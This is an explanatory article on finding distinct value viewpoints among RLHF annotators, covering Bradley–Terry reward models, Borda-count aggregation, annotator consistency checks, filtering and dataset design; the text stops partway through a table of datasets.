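# Finding distinct value viewpoints in human feedback data before training on it

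## What a single averaged preference score hides

Developers train a large language model first to predict text, then to follow instructions, and then on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. This last stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the people who make the judgements are called annotators. Annotators often disagree, sometimes because they are careless or the question is hard, and sometimes because they want different things from a model. The standard procedure combines all their judgements into one score per answer, as though every annotator held the same values. A developer who records which annotator made each judgement can test that assumption before training by looking for distinct sets of priorities among the annotators.

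### From labels to a trained model

An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the better one. Many interfaces offer a graded scale, such as five points with a tie in the middle or eight points with no tie, but developers usually reduce the response to a binary choice before training, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The resulting preference label records which answer one annotator judged better. For the most popular models, professional workforces produce the labels under long written instructions. In Lambert's example, a small contract costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches for six weeks. AI systems also supply some of the labels, but outsiders don't know what share.

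By the time a label reaches training, it usually contains only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, without the annotator's identity. Even published datasets seldom preserve who gave each label. HelpSteer2, a large open dataset from Nvidia, contains only combined scores for each answer, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that few datasets keep several annotators' individual labels for the same items.

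The developer next fits a reward model, which is a model that gives any answer a numerical score. Typically it is itself a language model with an extra final layer that outputs one number. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the dataset's labels as probable as possible under the formula. In *Lecture 2* of a course based on the book, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature."

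The reward model then steers the language model. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started, so the quantity to maximise is

average score − λ × (divergence from the starting model)

where the divergence measures how much the answer probabilities have changed and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/λ). With a small λ, a slight difference in score becomes a large difference in behaviour.

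### Two populations with the same data

Consider one prompt with two answers, X and Y. In 60% of annotators, each prefers X with probability 0.9. In the other 40%, each prefers Y with probability 0.9. The pooled rate for X is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

and the score gap that reproduces this rate is ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. Fitted separately, the two groups have gaps of +2.2 and −2.2. Nobody in the population has a gap near 0.32. It is not even the average of the gaps people do have, which would be 0.44, because the formula flattens strong preferences on their way to becoming probabilities.

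A different population, in which everyone leans mildly towards X and picks it with probability 0.58, would produce identical pooled data. Collecting more anonymous labels of the same kind would never distinguish the two populations, and the fitted reward model would be the same for both.

The consequences for users differ between the two populations. Suppose the language model starts out giving X and Y equally often. After training, it gives X 58% of the time with λ = 1 and 96% of the time with λ = 0.1. In the mild population this does little harm, since everyone gets an answer they slightly favour. In the divided population, 40% of people almost always get the answer they would reject nine times out of ten. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, reports that developers of many prominent systems take a majority vote on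 each pair before fitting anything, which discards the 58–42 split and records only a win for X.

Knowing which labels came from the same person would let us tell the populations apart. If each annotator judged two pairs that posed the same choice, and judged them independently, the two judgements would match 82% of the time in the divided population and 51% in the mild one.

A viewpoint is a pattern of priorities that several people share, regardless of the method used to find it. A cluster is the set of annotators an analyst assigns to one viewpoint. A split on a single prompt is weak evidence of either, since people can disagree on one question for many reasons. The evidence is stronger when the same people take the same side across many prompts.

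### Hidden context and the Borda count

In the 60/40 example, which has only two answers, the pooled score at least ranks the majority's choice first, but with three or more answers the ranking can be surprising. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyzed the general case in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and most later work on the problem starts from their framing. They use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects people's labels but does not reach the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator had in mind.

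One motivating example is an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A model trained on all users' pooled feedback therefore mentions the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it deprives low-income students of information they may need to get to college.

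Their main theorem states that with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a measure named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. Here, an answer's Borda count is its average rate of winning against the alternatives, across all annotators. When the reward model fits the data as well as it can, the win rates it predicts for each answer add up to the same total as that answer's actual win rates. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual total, which is the Borda ranking.

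The theorem is older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace its central identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and credit the 2023 paper with restating the result for language models. The theorem describes an ideal case, with unlimited data and a score for each answer that can be set independently. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, which can make the problem worse. The survey cites a proof that a restricted reward model can rank two answers in the opposite order from every annotator.

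An example in the appendix of *Distributional Preference Learning* shows how Borda count differs from average utility, where utility is a number for how much a person values an answer. Each annotator in the example always picks the answer with the higher utility.

| Answer | Utility to annotators | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of them, 0 for the other 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
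| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for the other 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Answer A has more than twice the average utility of answer B and beats it in 60% of comparisons. The 10% of people who give B a utility of 1 are all among the 40% who give A a utility of 0. The reward model still gives B the highest score, because B beats answer C in 90% of comparisons, while A beats C in only 60%.

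Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. With the same numbers, that product is 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, but the actual odds of A over C are 1.5, so no set of scores can reproduce all three win rates. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proved that in such cases training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model to the data, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. In this example, the closest model has B beating A about 54% of the time, although A actually beats B 60% of the time. Such a misfit is a sign that one score per answer is too few, but it doesn't show which people differ or why.

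Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which Halpern and colleagues note can be a virtue but can also produce blandness. Average utility is not obviously the right target either, since it gives more influence to people with stronger feelings, which Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves say could be dangerous. Borda count and average utility also rank answers the same way when the variation between people is roughly random noise of the same kind for every answer. But the developer has adopted a voting rule without deciding to, and cannot tell from the pooled labels whether the choice mattered.

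Even unlimited anonymous comparisons can fail to show which of two answers has the higher average utility. Suppose that in one population, half the people give answer B a utility 3 points above answer A and half put it 1 point below, so B is better on average. In another population, half put B 1 point above A and half put it 3 points below, so A is better on average. Both populations split 50–50 between the answers, so the comparisons can't distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues used this pair to prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons.

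Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the idea on real labels. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset mixes comparisons in which annotators chose the more helpful answer with others in which they chose the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on the mixture, then had all three score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into producing harmful material. The reward model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 4%, and the one trained on the mixture in 25%. This is good evidence that pooling labels made for different reasons causes practical problems. However, the hidden context was a difference in instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much annotators' own values differ.

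### What later work added

Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the labels, usually with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that this does not avoid the problem, because DPO also raises and lowers the probability of answers in Borda order. In one of their examples, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium length. Long and short tie for the highest average utility, yet medium comes first in the Borda ranking. It wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, but with a small λ the trained model can produce medium summaries most of the time.

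The ranking can also depend on which answers happen to be in the dataset. In another of their examples, raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% of the sample reverses the order of the other two, even though nobody's preferences change. Shirali and colleagues found similar effects when they estimated group preferences from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 Americans. Republicans and Democrats tended to give different answers when asked how likely they were to consider an electric car. Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was the second or third choice of each political group. A modest change in how often each option appeared produced a different winner. These results rely on survey answers and an assumed model of choice, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure how often it occurs in training data.

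Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the single reward model as representing a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's labels at once. They define an alignment method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number β sets how closely people's choices follow them. When each person contributes one comparison, every possible method has a distortion of at least about β/2. At β = 5, where a person picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99% of the time, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average utility. Standard RLHF does worse. Its distortion is at least roughly β for large β, and can grow exponentially in β when training penalizes moving away from the starting model. These are worst cases,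 and typical losses may be far smaller.

Nearly all of this work addresses the problem by learning more about the annotators. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person, instead of one, are enough to identify the mix of types in a population if the preferences have a suitably simple structure. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using the time a person takes to choose as a measure of how strongly they feel.

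### A few viewpoints, or scattered differences

These results hold whether or not annotators fall into groups. Borda count determines the ranking for two opposed camps and for a thousand people with different preferences alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one, but this doesn't distinguish the two cases either. When they trained one version on the HH-RLHF labels, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone, and only 53% with the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture indicates that something was missing from the data, but a developer could not have used it to tell whether annotators were applying two standards or many more.

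A model can match the preferences of a population as a whole while misrepresenting the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case with two equal groups, one of which chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall 50–50 split.

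If the average hides a few coherent viewpoints, a developer can describe them, consider whether each should influence training, and perhaps train a separate reward model for each. If the differences are scattered, any clusters an algorithm returns will be artefacts, and a model trained on them will serve groups that do not exist. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert still lists whether disagreement is noise or signal among the open questions about preference data.

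Researchers use Q methodology to find shared viewpoints. They ask people to rank the same set of statements, then group the people by how similar their whole rankings are. Comparing whole rankings instead of single answers can show whether people who agree on one matter also agree on the rest, as a coherent viewpoint would require.

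## Checking that disagreement reflects values and not noise

Before looking for viewpoints, a developer needs to know how much of the disagreement is stable enough to group, because a label that an annotator would have changed on another day is poor evidence of their viewpoint.

### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made an early count of the reasons annotators disagree. They released the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each labelled by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each labelled by three to five. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving aside pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

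The researchers then read samples of these pairs and judged why people had disagreed, allowing several causes per pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. Disagreement over different ways of refusing a request was a cause in 20% of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample, so the mix of causes depends heavily on the prompts.

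Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement comes from individual preference rather than annotator error, which goes somewhat beyond what they measured. They inferred the causes from the text, and no annotator judged the same pair twice, so the labels could still have been unstable. The study is better evidence that much of the disagreement in ordinary preference data concerns length and layout, so a cluster found in such data may just be people who like short answers.

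*Beyond Consensus* (2026) offers a later taxonomy, which sorts causes by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotator, and separately by whether the variation is systematic or random. Only systematic variation can support a grouping. The causes that matter most here leave different traces:

| Cause | Same person, asked again | Different people | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Answer often changes | Disagreement spreads across all kinds of items | Items with an obvious answer; timing |
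| Unclear instructions | Answer may hold steady | Disagreement falls when the instructions improve | Pilot round; written reasons |
| Different readings of the prompt | Answer may hold steady | Disagreement falls when the prompt is more specific | Clarified prompts |
| Taste in length or style | Answer mostly holds steady | Sides follow length or layout across topics | Pairs matched on length |
| Answer made up on the spot | Answer changes with the day or the wording | Little pattern across related items | Repeated and reworded items |
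| Settled difference in values | Answer holds steady, even when reworded | The same people side together on related items | All of the above |

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) gives a likely example of inattention. Annotators labelled the sentiment of political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Throughout the project, they confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels, which the researchers attributed to Setswana's indirect ways of criticizing people. In the later batches, confusion rose across every pair of labels and a standard agreement score fell from 92 to 60 out of 100, probably because the annotators were working carelessly.

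Lapses can also be correlated across annotators. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions shift many annotators' labels in the same direction. If everyone on one shift tires and starts picking the longer answer, they could look like a group with a shared viewpoint. Checking whether the members of a cluster worked on the same batches or at the same times would expose this.

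Unclear instructions are easiest to find in a pilot. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend examining each disagreement in the pilot and asking whether clearer guidelines would settle it. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Nuance*, add that annotators should explain their labels, since two people can choose the same answer for different reasons. But instructions can be too strict. Kraus and Kroll cite a project that classified television violence under rules written to maximize agreement. The annotators agreed well, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

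### Labels that may express no preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that many labels may not record a preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine or group the labels. They base this argument on three findings from survey research.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on many policy issues, many respondents' answers to the same question at different times were almost uncorrelated. He called such answers non-attitudes. People without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Results can change greatly when a survey adds a "don't know" option.

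Other researchers found that people often construct a preference when asked for it. They may choose A over B in a direct comparison but score B higher on a numerical scale, or respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". The political scientist John Zaller explained this by suggesting that people hold many considerations on an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. If so, a changeable answer still carries some information, and asking several times would recover the person's usual balance of considerations, which it couldn't do if the person had no attitude on the issue.

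Annotators can also understand the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each could answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they reached their judgements, or testing whether particular items work differently across populations.

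The researchers looked for these patterns in two datasets. In one, PRISM, people score chatbot replies. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. By hand, they classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as signs of confusion about the task, and 1 as a real but unsettled view. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a reply that declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive.

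The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases show that empty labels exist but not how common they are. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a preference about the content, so they classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also unclear, because two reported counts can't describe the same pool of pairs. The main table lists 136 inconsistent pairs of scores out of 683 (20%), while a robustness check at the same similarity threshold lists 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%).

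In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. An annotator's two scores for a pair were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a rewording about "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". But the average score for the rewording was also 15 points lower, so annotators may have seen a difference that the researchers thought irrelevant.

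Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these inconsistencies are not just carelessness, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. For a developer looking for viewpoints, the amount of inconsistency matters more than its cause, and measuring that amount requires repeated items.

### How often people repeat themselves

The best data on whether people give the same answer when asked again come from moral choices rather than judgements of model answers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger study, with 82 participants, six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. On one of these choices, the group split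 53–47, yet the average participant made their own more frequent choice 86% of the time. On three choices designed to be easy, that figure was at least 99%.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some seemed to simplify their reasoning over the sessions, using fewer of the patients' features, while others varied without a clear direction. Whether a person has changed their mind or is wavering affects which of their labels to use. Presenting the same choice twice isn't enough to tell the difference, but with four or more presentations, a single lasting switch looks different from going back and forth.

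Model answers are longer and harder to compare than two lists of patient features, and people seem to judge them less consistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time (74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better"). The scale allowed ties, so some changes were probably moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. Ten people is a very small sample, and even if every judgement were independent, the margin of error on the 68% would be about 11 points either way. Still, a developer who assumes that annotators would nearly always repeat their labels is probably wrong.

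### A ceiling on what groups could explain

To interpret how often people agree with each other, we need to know how often each person would give the same label again. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared AI-written research reports, and any two of them agreed on 71.4% of pairs. If each expert would repeat their own label only 71.4% of the time, there are no stable differences between them to cluster, but if they would repeat it 90% of the time, those differences are substantial. No expert labeled the same pair twice, so we can't tell which is the case.

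A developer can collect the missing information during normal labelling:

1. Show each annotator 5–8% of their items a second time, preferably in another session and at least 20 items later. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15–20 repeats per person. In their example of a $5,000 labelling job, repeating 5% of the items adds $250.
2. Swap the order of the answers on the repeat. Someone who always clicks on the left will then contradict themselves every time.
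3. Include some pairs with an obvious correct response. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which annotators rated how similar two answers were, used pairs of identical answers, and 46 of 48 ratings were the expected maximum.
4. On the same set of items, calculate *w*, the rate at which a person's two labels match, and *b*, the rate at which labels from two different people match.

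The share of the disagreement that stable differences between people could account for is then

(w − b) / (1 − b)

Suppose annotator i picks answer A with probability p_i. Two independent labels from that person differ with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i). Two labels from different people differ with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of the p_i. Then w − b is twice the variance of p_i across people, and 1 − b is twice the total variance of the labels on that item. A perfect grouping would reproduce every p_i, so no grouping can explain a larger share of the label variance than (w − b)/(1 − b).

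In a hypothetical project with 200 annotators and 20 repeats each, repeated labels match 80% of the time and labels from different people match 65% of the time. The ceiling on the share of disagreement that values can explain is therefore 0.15/0.35, or 43%. The other 57% would remain even if every annotator had their own reward model. The developer then looks only at pairs whose answers are about equally long. Repeated labels still match 80% of the time, but labels from different people now match 74% of the time, so the ceiling for these pairs is 0.06/0.26, or 23%. Much of the stable disagreement was about length, and values can account for at most part of what remains.

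The kidney study gives a more encouraging result. On the choice that split people 53–47, answers from two different participants would match about 50% of the time. The reported stability implies that two answers from the same participant would match roughly 80% of the time, so the ceiling is around 60%. The 80% match rate is close to the 82% for repeated judgements from the divided population in the earlier 60/40 example. But the researchers picked this choice because they expected it to be controversial, so a random sample of preference pairs would probably have a lower ceiling.

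Annotators who remember their first answer raise w, which makes the ceiling too high, while real changes of mind lower w. Both rates also come from a sample, so a developer should recalculate them on many random resamples of the annotators to see how much the ceiling varies. A high ceiling shows that people differ in stable ways, but a developer needs separate tests to find out whether they fall into a few groups.

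Annotators' inconsistency on repeated items also limits how accurately any model could predict individual labels. If w, the rate at which annotators repeat their own label, is 68%, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, even a model given every annotator's exact label probabilities would be right between 68% and 80% of the time. The upper figure is (1 + √(2w − 1))/2, and applies if everyone is equally consistent on every item. A model can be right more often than two people agree, so the 71.4% agreement between people in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* is not a limit on accuracy, although the paper treats it as a practical upper bound. If 80% of people prefer A, two randomly chosen people agree 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time.

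### Filters that remove a minority

Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping the annotators with the lowest consistency scores flips the majority's harm judgement on 18.6% of prompts, a figure based only on PluriHarms. For each person, the researchers took the scores for prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided their variance by the variance expected from random sets of the same person's scores. They split annotators at the median of this ratio, repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt, and took a majority vote, with 50 out of 100 as the threshold for "harmful". Compared with the result from all annotators, the judgement flipped on 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't give the total number of prompts, so readers can't check the percentage against these counts.

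It's also doubtful that this filter removes noise. Nobody in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice, and the ratio measures how much a person's scores vary between different prompts on a theme. Someone who condemns every prompt about self-harm will look more consistent than someone who distinguishes a request for safety advice from a request for instructions. The less consistent half also gave scores 13 points lower on average. The filter may have changed the majority by removing people with more permissive or more finely graded views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

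Filters based on agreement with other annotators can also remove people who genuinely disagree. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets in which earlier checks had identified 15% and 19% of annotators as spammers. The filters worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of annotators. Beyond about 5%, they increasingly removed people who disagreed, and the average labels moved further from those of the genuine annotators. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, so a filter that looks for erratic labelling will miss them.

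Filtering annotators by their agreement with the majority can fail to distinguish people who read the task differently from people who click at random. Suppose 80% of annotators read the task one way and 20% another, the two readings favour opposite answers on half the pairs, and each annotator gives the answer their reading favours 90% of the time. Two people with the same reading match on 82% of pairs. A minority annotator matches a majority annotator on 82% of the pairs where the readings favour the same answer and 18% of the rest, for an average of 50%. Someone who clicks at random also matches the majority 50% of the time. Repeated items can distinguish the two, because the minority annotator matches their own earlier label 82% of the time and the random clicker only 50%.

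In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated a population with the same 80/20 split. Models that assumed one correct label per item got steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels as the share of divisive items grew. Ivey et al.'s model allows a different correct label for each group, and its estimates of annotators' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a leading single-label model. But it requires each annotator's group as an input, which is what a developer looking for viewpoints is trying to find out.

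The safer filters check whether annotators repeat their own earlier answers, or whether they correctly answer items that don't depend on values. Even these filters need a cautious threshold. An annotator who matches their earlier answers 80% of the time in the long run has about a 3% chance of matching on 60% or fewer of 20 repeated items. In a pool of 1,000 equally careful annotators, about 30 would score that low by chance.

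Before removing anyone, a developer can check whether the flagged annotators agree with each other on items that weren't used to flag them. Random clickers will match about half the time, while people who share an interpretation will match more often. Annotators who always click on the same side can also match, but the developer will already have caught them by repeating items with the responses swapped. It also helps to ask some of the flagged annotators for their reasons and to compare the flagged group's backgrounds with those of the remaining annotators.

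Someone who is nearly indifferent between two answers will switch more often than someone with strong views, even when reading carefully. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the clear preferences to train and test its model, which left 291 of 673 labels. That is a reasonable way to get a cleaner signal, but in a search for viewpoints it would discard much of the evidence that some people are in the middle and make the remaining annotators look more polarized than the population they came from. A developer should therefore run the grouping both with and without the flagged annotators and mild preferences. If a viewpoint appears in only one of the two runs, the filter may have created or erased it.

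## Collecting data in which viewpoints can be seen

Developers can't find viewpoints in labels, even perfectly repeatable ones, unless they can tell which labels came from the same person. The data need an identifier for each annotator, many labels from each, and a way to compare annotators, which can be either items that several of them judged or a model that relates different items to each other. Most public preference datasets lack annotator identifiers.

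### Why one answer per person is not enough

In the earlier 60/40 example, we could tell the two populations apart using two judgements of the same choice. We can also do this using answers to different questions. Suppose two equally large groups answer two yes-or-no questions. People in one group say yes to each question with probability 0.9, and people in the other with probability 0.1. On each question, 50% of all answers are yes, the same as if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

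Pairs of answers from the same person distinguish a population with these two groups from a population of coin-tossers. In the first group 81% say yes twice, and in the second 1% do, so 41% of the whole population says yes twice. Only 25% of coin-tossers would.

So two answers per person can show that people differ in a way that carries over from one question to another, but not that they fall into groups. In a second population, the probability of saying yes might vary smoothly from person to person, with more people near 0 and 1 than in the middle. If these probabilities have the same average and variance as in the two-group population, 41% of people will again say yes twice. If the smooth distribution is also symmetric, even three answers per person won't distinguish the two populations.

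Four answers per person are barely enough to distinguish a smooth spectrum of views from two groups. If the smooth population follows a beta distribution (a standard family of curves for probabilities), 67.2% of its members give the same answer all four times, compared with 65.6% in the two-group population. Detecting that gap would take several thousand people. With 20 answers each, about 10% of the smooth population says yes between 8 and 12 times, compared with fewer than 0.1% of the two-group population. Collecting more labels per person therefore helps distinguish groups from a spectrum far more than recruiting more people does.

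More groups also require more answers per person. With K groups and interchangeable questions, the unknowns are K probabilities of a yes answer, one per group, and K − 1 group sizes. If each person answers n questions, the shares of people with 0, 1, ..., n yes answers give n independent numbers. The developer therefore needs at least 2K − 1 answers per person, which is three for two groups and seven for four. These minimums assume an unlimited number of people and a known number of groups.

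Small groups are harder to find when there are few annotators. If 5% of the population holds a viewpoint, a pool of 100 annotators has a 12% chance of including two or fewer people who hold it.

### What preference comparisons can recover

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) proved a related result for preference labels in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. In their model, a list of features describes each answer, each person gives every feature a weight, and the weighted sum is the score in the Bradley–Terry formula. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, every comparison splits 50–50, whatever the weights are. Collecting one comparison per person therefore can't reveal the weights, however many people take part.

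Their remedy is to offer three answers instead of two. Suppose three answers differ only in how cautious they are, half the population prefers more caution, and half prefers less. Each person prefers their favoured neighbour with odds of 9 to 1. Any two of the answers still split the population 50–50. But when people choose one answer out of all three, the middle one gets

1 / (9 + 1 + 1/9) ≈ 10%

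of the choices, whereas coin-tossers would give it 33%. A general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, states that single choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of weights. It requires unlimited people, scores that are linear in known features, answers that vary enough on those features, and no relation between a person's weights and the answers they see. The distribution also must not have extremely heavy tails.

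The improvement in their experiment was modest. They simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, who each made one choice among short phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Models fitted to the inferred groups predicted the choices of the two opposed personalities with 52% and 55% accuracy when there were two options, and 58% for both when there were three. Models trained on more data with the true personality labels reached 76% and 77%.

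The assumption about features does much of the work in the theorem. *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models* (2022) proved that, without such an assumption, some mixtures of rankings are impossible to recover uniquely from choices. Here is a simple case with four answers:

- In one population, half the people rank them A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C.
- In the other, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D.

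The two populations produce the same first choices no matter which of the four answers a developer offers, or how many at once. They differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. A developer looking for viewpoints wants to know this, and two choices from each person would be enough to find out.

Chidambaram and colleagues say in their abstract that the case against binary comparisons holds for any finite amount of data per person, but they prove it only for one comparison per person. They also show that a person's weights can be recovered from many varied comparisons by that person. This requires at least as many comparisons as there are features, and it assumes that the person's exact probability of choosing each option is known. In practice, estimating that probability would mean asking the person to make the same comparison repeatedly. A real reward model has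 far too many features for this, so a developer has to pool people into groups or use a short list of features.

A 50–50 split can also mean that nobody had a preference and the interface forced them to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that repeated labels, which measure lasting disagreement, can't show how many people had no preference, but a "no preference" option can. A developer needs both to tell whether a population is divided, indifferent or inconsistent.

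Measuring lasting disagreement separately for each pair of answers would be expensive. Suppose the disagreement on one pair lies 0.1 from the developer's threshold, on a scale where a perfect, permanent 50–50 split scores 1. The guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues derive requires about 15,000 people to judge that pair twice each for 95% confidence. That bound is cautious, and an ordinary margin of error suggests about 400 people would be enough. Even so, a developer will have to average over many pairs, as the earlier calculation of the ceiling on disagreement did.

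### Shared items, or a model that links different ones

Two annotators who each judge 300 pairs drawn at random from a pool of 30,000 will share only three pairs on average, which is too few to tell whether they agree. With 100 shared pairs, the standard error of the correlation between their labels is about 0.1. The simplest solution is to have every annotator judge the same core set of pairs.

The alternative is to assume a relationship between items. *One for All* (2022) places items and people in a single space, where each person prefers the items nearer to them, and derives how many items and comparisons per person are enough to locate everyone. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, use language models instead. One model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a short description of the values behind them, and a second model predicts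 the person's other ratings from that description. Two people can receive similar descriptions even if they rated none of the same items. On the four larger datasets they tested, the descriptions kept over 70% of the predictive information in the ratings.

Linking models make much more data usable, but the resulting groups depend partly on the links the model makes. If the language model treats a dislike of profanity as a sign of wanting religious content treated with respect, it may group two people who would have disagreed had they compared the same pair of responses. The developer can check for such errors with a core set of shared items.

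The two answers in each core item also have to take different stances, because otherwise no label can reveal a disagreement. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, cite the Community Alignment researchers, whose preference dataset includes annotators' demographics, for the finding that people's preferences vary far more than model outputs do. They attribute this partly to the usual practice of giving annotators similar answers to compare. A good core set would therefore include pairs written to set one value against another, with the same length and layout.

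### What existing datasets permit

Few datasets combine many labels per person with many people per item. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants stated their priorities in a survey, then talked to chatbots about subjects they chose, rated the replies, and explained their ratings. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presented safety judgements from a demographically varied group of raters. In the version that *SimBench* (2025) describes, people in the United States and India read conversations with a chatbot and judged whether its last reply was unsafe.

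The table compares these with two datasets that Sorensen and colleagues also used, OpinionQA (American survey answers) and a collection of hate speech judgements. The averages are calculated from the reported totals, which for the last two rows describe the versions Sorensen and colleagues prepared.

| Dataset | People | Labels per person | People per item | Also recorded | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
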